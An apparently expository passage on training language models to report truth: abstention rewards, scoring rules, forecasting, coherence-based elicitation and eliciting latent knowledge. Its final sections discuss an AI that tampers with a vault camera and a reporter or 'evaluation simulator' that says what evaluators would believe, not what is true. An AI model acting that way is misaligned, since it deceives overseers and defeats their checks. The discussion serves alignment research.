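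The training algorithm samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose one response abstains and the rest are wrong. If everything except a correct answer earns −1, all the responses score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. With three rewards, the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. In general, abstaining becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and less likely when the reverse is true, which is the 50% rule.

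Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages. They used three rewards, with the highest for a correct answer, a lower one for declining to answer, and the lowest for a wrong answer. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The truthfulness score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, rose from 5.3 to 37.2. Training with two rewards, which scored declining to answer the same as a wrong answer, produced more correct answers (60.3%) but twice as many wrong ones (39.5%). Without the web pages, training with three rewards reduced wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, but correct answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%. The model improved there by declining to answer more often, not by learning more facts.

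The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. If it is $a$, the break-even confidence is $(1+a)/2$:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The neutral reward gave the best truthfulness score, but that score also counts an abstention as zero, so the result mostly shows that models do best on the measure they are trained for. Comparing the rows is more informative. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 points and reduced correct answers by 6.1 points, so about 63% of the answers the model gave up would have been right, within the 50 to 75% that the thresholds predict. Between −0.5 and 0, the same calculation gives about 13%, well below the predicted 25 to 50%. The model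 seems to have been overconfident about its weakest answers, although each row comes from a separate training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

These rewards work only if some quantity inside the model correlates with being right, and that quantity could be how strongly the training text supports an answer. Wei and colleagues tested on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, among other benchmarks. Both take their answers from Wikipedia, which is also standard training text. If a Wikipedia article is wrong, an answer key based on it rewards the model for repeating the error. These rewards can teach a model to separate well-supported answers from poorly supported ones, but not to notice when a well-supported answer is false.

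Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 2026 knowledge test from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. In October 2026, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's published scores imply a rate of roughly 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

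A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers on this test, 68%, but its net score (correct minus wrong) was 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong and rarely declined to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, although its published figures imply only about 59% correct answers. The incentive to guess may now be weakening somewhat. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the firm's overall ranking of models, and avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5%.

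### Scoring a probability

Events that happen after the training text ends provide labels that don't come from the corpus. A model usually can't be sure of such events, so the reward has to encourage it to report its real credence. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. The most common is the Brier score, where $p$ is the reported probability, $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better:

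$$(p - y)^2$$

For a forecaster whose real credence is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only if $p = q$. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 gets an average penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 for reporting 0.9. Not every reasonable-looking score works this way. If the penalty were the plain distance between $p$ and $y$, the average would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain.

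In the earlier example of ninety copied documents against ten, next-token loss favors giving the majority's answer, A, a probability of 0.90. Suppose instead that a model forecast many disputes like this one, each with an observable outcome. The average penalty would be about 0.75 for reporting 0.90 for A, but 0.07 for reporting 0.07. This reward favors weighing sources by their accuracy, as shown by events rather than by agreement with other documents.

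### Training on the news

In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is another proper scoring rule. They tested the model on 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Training improved the model's Brier score by 27%, from 0.2472 to 0.1793. Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.2175 to 0.1042. The trained model also beat a model from the same family that had seven times as many parameters but not this training, which scored 0.2111.

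The original model's Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Its logarithmic score was worse than that forecaster's, at −0.721 compared with −0.693.

Much of the improvement may have come from better calibration alone. The part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration is roughly at least the square of the calibration error, so its minimum was about 0.047 before training and 0.011 after. If the true values are close to these minimums, better calibration accounts for about half of the gain. A model can improve its calibration by making its probabilities less extreme, without getting better at telling which events will happen.

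Forecasting questions about the past are useful only if the model can't look up or remember the outcome. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish outcomes that leak through the model's inputs, such as a search result from after the event, from outcomes that leak through its training text. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that early studies reporting near-expert forecasting suffered from both kinds of leakage.

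Turtel and colleagues gave their model only articles with a clear publication date before the forecast. A separate model, without access to the forecasts, used later reports to determine what had happened. The researchers also chose training events from after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. But Qwen3 came out in April 2025, and the training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025, so this safeguard works only if the stated cutoff is accurate. Leakage can't easily explain the whole gain, because the model had the same memory before this training and did poorly. All four researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers the platform that generated the data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released the model and the data for others to check.

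### Agents that search before they forecast

Two studies from October 2026 trained agents that search for their own evidence. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Amazon, trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The agent forecast most events on several dates and could search only news published by each date. All the events came after the model's public release, which is a stronger safeguard against the model having seen the outcomes in training than a stated training cutoff.

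Ye and colleagues used questions with two or more outcomes and summed the squared errors over all outcomes, so their Brier scores are higher. The score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on new events from the same source, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on a second benchmark. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771 and 0.680. On the first benchmark, where a crowd forecast was available, the trained agent still did worse than the crowd.

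Even with a proper scoring rule, the training algorithm can reward exaggeration. It compares the rewards of several sampled forecasts for the same question, and the standard version then divides them by their spread. Suppose the sampled forecasts all lie close to $p$, and the event really has probability $q$. Under the Brier score, the average push on $p$ is proportional to

$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p$$

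This is zero when the model reports $q$. If the event happens, however, the rewards have a spread proportional to $1-p$, and if it doesn't, a spread proportional to $p$. Dividing by these spreads changes the push to

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

The push no longer depends on what the model reports, so for any event with a probability above 0.5, it keeps driving the forecast toward certainty. Ye and colleagues show that, in the general case, the division can distort the target in other ways too. In their experiments, keeping the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened the probability scores, but it barely changed accuracy, which is how often the outcome the model rated most likely occurred. Checking accuracy alone would therefore have missed the problem.

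The other agent study, *Do Your Own Research* (2026), by Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Its leak filter blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the forecast and used another language model to screen the rest. On 265 new questions, the trained agent scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. The researchers present their agent as ahead of every leading model they tested.

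But none of those models did better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Declined questions also score 0.25, so a model that refused every question would have come first. Market prices scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues made the task hard by picking questions on which the market was undecided and hiding the prices from the models. Training did reduce calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions on which the agent submitted a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%. The researchers work for a company, Future Principle, and received computing credits from Prime Intellect, Amazon and Google. Prime Intellect also hosts the training environment they released.

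Having a model forecast events before they happen removes most of the leakage problem. Han, Zhang and colleagues' *FutureWorld* (2026) system writes about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and keeps around 500. An agent searches the web and makes forecasts, which the system stores. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes the rewards and updates the model. Han and colleagues report that accuracy and calibration improved over successive rounds for three open models. The method is limited to questions that resolve quickly, such as whether the high in Dallas on a certain day will be 84 or 85°F.

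Lee and colleagues point out that real outcomes are also a noisy signal. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability of 0.7 loses 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which is three times out of ten. So one outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. Because most questions have only a few possible answers, a model can also earn a high reward with bad reasoning.

### Mathematics against the literature

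Mathematical answers can be checked without waiting for an event or relying on a report of one. Krestnikov's small models mostly showed no preference for correct algebra over a false rule that turned $a(b+c)$ into $ab + c$, because the corpus contained both equally often. If $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 4$, a calculator shows that the correct expression equals 14, while the false rule gives 10. A reward based on the calculator's result would favor the correct rule even if nearly all the training text used the false one.

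A reward for the right final number can reinforce faulty steps that happen to lead to it. Proof-checking software such as Lean is stricter, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

The clearest case of a model contradicting its literature is the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He found that in a suitable grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, and he conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. Most mathematicians who wrote about the conjecture expected it to be true. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved it, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported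 that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

A model that based its credence on what people had written about the conjecture would have called it probably true. The output followed the facts where the literature's expectation was wrong, as truth tracking requires. There have been other successes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from later in 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems with checkable answers, and has helped solve long-open problems.

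A claim can agree with a corpus by fitting with the rest of the text, though, as well as by appearing often. The corpus was wrong about the conjecture, but it also contains the definitions, theorems and methods of proof needed to disprove it, and these are overwhelmingly correct. A valid disproof fits with all of them. The case therefore shows that a model can do much more than count documents, because it can draw conclusions from its corpus that contradict an opinion repeated there. It doesn't show what a model would do if the premises in its training text were wrong too.

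The disproof is even weaker evidence about how the model represents truth internally. The model might have given the conjecture a high probability if asked before it found the argument. Success also depends partly on checking, since a model can propose many arguments, most of them wrong, and rely on a check to find the valid one. Outsiders also can't train probes on the model because it is unreleased. Probing an open model that can solve three-step equations without writing out any working, as suggested earlier, would be a better guide to internal representation than any single proof.

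### Questions without a checker

Most disputed claims in history or medicine can't be settled by a calculation or by an event on a known date, so the value of these rewards depends partly on whether their effects carry over to other kinds of questions. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but wrong answers also fell on three other sets of factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and correct ones rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. A model trained instead to say "I don't know" to questions it had repeatedly failed declined 91.3% of the same maths problems, most of which the original model could solve. Rewarding answers and abstentions together seems to teach something more general than a habit of refusing.

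The training may carry over as a better sense of what the model knows, or just as more caution. Ye and colleagues have the most detailed evidence. When they gave the original and trained models the same articles and let neither search, the trained model scored better by about 0.06. Without any articles, the trained model scored 0.765, close to the 0.771 for treating all outcomes as equally likely, while the original scored a worse 0.801. Much of the training's effect was therefore to correct forecasts that were worse than an even split. The larger gain with articles suggests that the trained model also learned to get more out of what it read. Its own searches mattered less, since other models' forecasts were only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles it had found than with those the original model had found.

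A model can be well calibrated while only agreeing with its training text. Suppose that claims supported by nine in ten documents turn out to be right 97% of the time. A model that gave every such claim a credence of 0.97, including the false ones, would be perfectly calibrated on them as a group. An average over many claims can't reveal this problem, and neither can a benchmark whose answer key contains the same false claims. Detecting it requires testing the model on claims that most of the text supports but that a check has shown to be false.

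Forecasting could help show whether a model tracks truth or only agrees with its training text, if the questions were about measurements nobody has made yet. For example, a psychology finding may appear in hundreds of textbooks and articles, all based on one small experiment. The result of a much larger replication would be a future event for the model to predict, and also evidence about whether the textbooks are right. Researchers could train a model on the outcomes of many replications, then test it on replications still under way of well-known findings in other fields. A model that relied on how often a finding appears in text would do badly on findings that fail to replicate, while one that had learned to consider sample sizes and methods would do better. Researchers could check the second model's activations for a signal that predicts failure.

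Replications would still not help check claims that no future observation will settle, such as claims about who started a medieval fire. For those, a developer can reward a model for consistent answers, but consistent answers can all be wrong.

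## Training models to agree with themselves

True claims never contradict one another, whereas a false claim usually conflicts with something. A developer could therefore train a model to give consistent answers, in the hope that this favors true ones. This requires no answer key, so it might work on questions whose answers nobody can check. Contrast-consistent search used a small part of this idea by requiring a probe to treat "yes" and "no" as opposites. Newer methods look for agreement between answers to many different questions.

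### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model and a list of unlabeled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of true/false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, they define mutual predictability as

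$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

To compute each term, they put the other labeled claims in the prompt and record the probability the model gives to the remaining claim's label. The total is high if all the labels seem to follow one rule that the model can pick up from examples.

"Everything is true" is also an easy rule to pick up. The full score therefore subtracts $\mathcal{I}(D)$, which counts pairs of labels that contradict each other:

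$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The method checks only for simple contradictions. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, and two responses can't each be better than the other. The weight $\alpha$ is between 20 and 50.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Give a few claims, usually eight, random labels.
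2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labeling the two claims involved and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score has risen. If the score has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

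The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start, but only about a 1% chance after 2,000 steps. The search can therefore escape early mistakes and later settle on a solution.

Wen and colleagues then finetuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels they had found and tested them on new examples. This table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of the same models trained on labels from other sources:

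| Task | Labels from the search | Answer key | Individual people | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 |
| Which chatbot response is better? | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which of two bloggers is male? | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 |

Contrast-consistent search reached only 67%, 63% and 53% on the first three tasks. The new results were so close to those obtained with an answer key that the researchers suspected they had accidentally trained on the answers. They deleted the labels from their files and reran the search, and one of them reproduced the findings on a different model with separate code.

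The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant here because the search could have chosen labels that mark popular myths as true, but it mostly chose the correct ones. This could still be agreement with the training text, which also contains debunkings of those myths. In the chatbot task, the "correct" answer is the majority vote of four people, so doing better than labels from single annotators means predicting human preferences with less noise.

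People were right only 60% of the time on the blogger task, so the method can outperform human judges. This doesn't show that it can go beyond what the training text supports, because that text probably contains many posts whose authors mention their gender.

Much of the gain may come from showing the model what the task is rather than from coherence. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, put examples with random labels in the prompt. These examples can't teach the model which claims are true, but they alone closed 53 to 93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. The most useful parts of Wen and colleagues' method were enforcing consistency and reusing the model's own predictions as examples for the next round. Shrivastava and colleagues also warn that some of the TruthfulQA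 performance may be due to leaked answers.

### When something else is more salient than truth

A search for coherent labels finds whichever concept the model most readily applies to the task, which researchers call the most salient concept. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. They defined that poem as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance. The model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so making its labels more consistent could not reveal the researchers' preference.

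These methods can pick out something other than truth in the same way. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested contrast-consistent search, other probes and several ways of prompting. They did not test internal coherence maximization, but they included a method that needs less compute, reuses the model's predictions and had produced about equally accurate labels in earlier work.

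In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Altering the punctuation of one solution instead left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and altering its tense left most within 2. The professor was right only half the time, but the methods had no labels from which to learn that, and deferring to a professor on school maths is not unreasonable.

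Political statements caused a more serious failure. Canavan and colleagues used comments from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled separately for correctness and political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. A model of this size may lack the information to judge whether many of the statements are correct, which would leave little besides political leaning to base the labels on. But a user without an answer key would see only confident labels and could not tell that they reflected political leaning.

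The researchers tried two remedies, but neither was reliable across the datasets. In the first, they trained a probe with the contrast-consistent loss on the difficult task and with ordinary labels on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers. They intended the labels to steer the probe toward truth and away from other salient properties. In the second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, hoping that some would detect truth, and weighted them by their agreement with one another or by their performance on the number comparisons. Only ensembles built from the directions in which "yes" and "no" activations differed most avoided following political leaning on the PolitiFact statements.

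Two further tests removed conditions that benchmarks usually provide. Many methods need a mix of true and false examples, but someone looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have safe ones. When at least 99% of the unlabeled command sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained only on number comparisons didn't depend on this mix. It reached 0.87 in a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 in the smaller one. In the second test, the methods scored political opinions, which have no correct answer, about as confidently as maths solutions.

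### Coherent falsehoods and the model's prior

Even if truth is the most salient concept, a body of falsehoods can be consistent, as Krestnikov's false algebra rule was. Wen and colleagues illustrate their score with the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. If we reverse both claims, they still don't contradict each other, and each still helps to predict the other. Only the higher probability that the model already assigns to the original pair counts against the reversed one.

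That view can have a strong effect. When all the starting labels in a TruthfulQA search were wrong, final accuracy dropped only moderately. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reply to the objection mainly by arguing that the pretrained model's prior, the probabilities it assigns before any search, already makes most coherent falsehoods unlikely because they contradict the training data.

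They define the coherence of a complete set of answers $\pi$ to questions $s_1, \dots, s_n$ as its log-probability under the model, adding one answer at a time:

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P\big(\pi(s_i) \mid \pi(s_1), \dots, \pi(s_{i-1})\big)$$

Training a model to agree with itself can favor an answer that is not the most common one. In one example, 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 30% put mayonnaise. With fries, 35% choose ketchup and 30% choose mayonnaise. But everyone who has mayonnaise with one has it with the other. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most common combination, at 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup, so mayonnaise is the most coherent answer to both questions. Similarly, the training could favor a less common answer over a popular myth if that answer fits better with everything else in the corpus.

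Some evidence suggests that this helps expose false answers. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult maths problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. Judging each solution separately, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the wrong ones higher probabilities than the honest ones. But across about five related problems, the honest solutions raised one another's probabilities more than the deceptive ones did. However, the researchers asked GPT-5 for convincing errors, not errors that all follow one false rule, so the experiment doesn't test the objection.

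Answers can also get worse as they become more coherent. In a setup the researchers describe as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revised each of its answers to 12 science questions and four emotional ones to fit the others. It ended up answering the science questions in an emotional style, describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation".

The reply is weakest where most of the corpus repeats the same error. In the copied-source example, 90 documents copied a weak source and ten copied a better one. If they do this on many questions, a model that has learned the corpus gives the weak source's complete set of answers a probability of 0.9 and the better source's set 0.1. Their coherence is $\log_2 0.9 = -0.15$ and $\log_2 0.1 = -3.32$. Maximizing coherence therefore selects the weak source's answers and turns a credence of 0.90 in answer A into certainty. Mutual predictability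 wouldn't help, because the model can predict each answer in either set from the others. Both sets get the maximum score, so the outcome could depend on the random starting labels.

Qiu and colleagues predict this failure when the true set of answers is no more coherent than the average set drawn from the prior. In this example the average is −0.47, and the better source's answers score lower, at −3.32. Even a true set with above-average coherence might not be chosen, because the search selects for the most coherent set, and a false one can be more coherent.

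The paper also proves a theorem about methods that penalize sets of answers for being improbable under a prior. The best guarantee of worst-case accuracy comes from the prior closest to the distribution that generated the data, and the researchers argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns only a lower bound for very unlucky outcomes, and that they haven't compared coherence with other penalties in practice. For truth tracking, though, the definition of accuracy matters more:

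$$\alpha(\pi) = \Pr\left[\pi(s) = \pi^*(s)\right]$$

The reference answers $\pi^*$ come from the same distribution that generated the data. If the data are the pretraining text, accuracy in this theorem means agreement with the corpus.

Qiu and colleagues add that stronger reasoning can uncover contradictions that aren't obvious from the text, and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture supports this. Their historical argument is less convincing. They write that conflict with new observations almost always exposes mistaken ideologies, such as the moral defense of slavery, but a model that only reconciles its existing answers gets no new observations. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to extract knowledge beyond what humans have, because salient and consistent human beliefs may be wrong.

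### Reporting the facts or what a person would believe

Even if a model has worked out that people are wrong, its training may not lead it to say so. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) takes its title from the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including things its trainers can't see.

They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system picks the actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers would add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They would train it on cases simple enough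 for people to be sure of the answer.

Two different reporters could do perfectly in this training. A direct translator reports where the diamond is according to the predictor. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator will report that the diamond is gone and the simulator will report that it is safe. But they give the same answers in every training case, so they have the same loss. If people mislabel some of the cases, the simulator has a lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

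A reward for consistency would not generally distinguish a reporter that says what is true from one that simulates what a person would believe. Suppose the question is whether a diamond is still in a vault. Someone who sees only the camera footage might think it is, while someone who sees only a weight sensor reading might think it is gone. A reporter that simulated whichever person had the relevant view would contradict itself, and a consistency penalty would count against it. The penalty would not affect a reporter that simulated one person with a coherent but mistaken picture of the whole vault.

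### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the model considers it the most probable one. They also replace the human simulator with a more general evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator, human or machine, would accept.

Let $D$ be the model's answer, $y^*$ the best answer given the available information, and $E$ the answer the evaluator believes. Compare two goals that a model could learn:

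$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \tilde U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = E \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the evaluator is always right during training, $E$ equals $y^*$ in every training case, and the same answers maximize both goals. Suppose an engineer correctly labels thousands of pieces of code as working or faulty. One model learns to recognize working code, and another learns to predict the engineer's verdict. They will disagree only on code with a fault subtle enough to fool the engineer. According to the theorem, if such cases exist outside training, any training method that doesn't favor one model over another when both perform optimally in training may produce the evaluation simulator.

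The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable model is then an evaluation simulator. This second theorem needs extra assumptions, including that the model's answers affect only its score. Mistakes that the model can't predict don't necessarily have this effect.

Both theorems assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one variable. A real model might have no concept that matches the question, which would make honesty hard even to define. The theorems also apply to models that answer optimally in every training situation, which is an idealization.

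The title is stronger than the main theorem, which shows that training isn't guaranteed to produce an honest model but doesn't show that it won't. The theorem gives no probability that training will produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that the most natural way for a reporter to answer would be to translate the predictor's existing understanding. If training favors natural solutions, it could then produce an honest model. The main theorem also doesn't apply to an evaluator that is never wrong, and a proof checker for formal mathematics comes close to that.

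Developers could also use a training method that favors some ways of computing an answer over others. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a model's internal workings, for example to penalize answers computed from what the evaluator would believe. This requires a way to recognize such a computation, and a probe trained only on cases where people are right would have the same ambiguity as the reporter. It would help to add training cases where people are wrong and a better check has found the answer, because a model that simulates ordinary people would fail them. A model that simulates the better check would still pass, and it would give wrong answers wherever that check is wrong.
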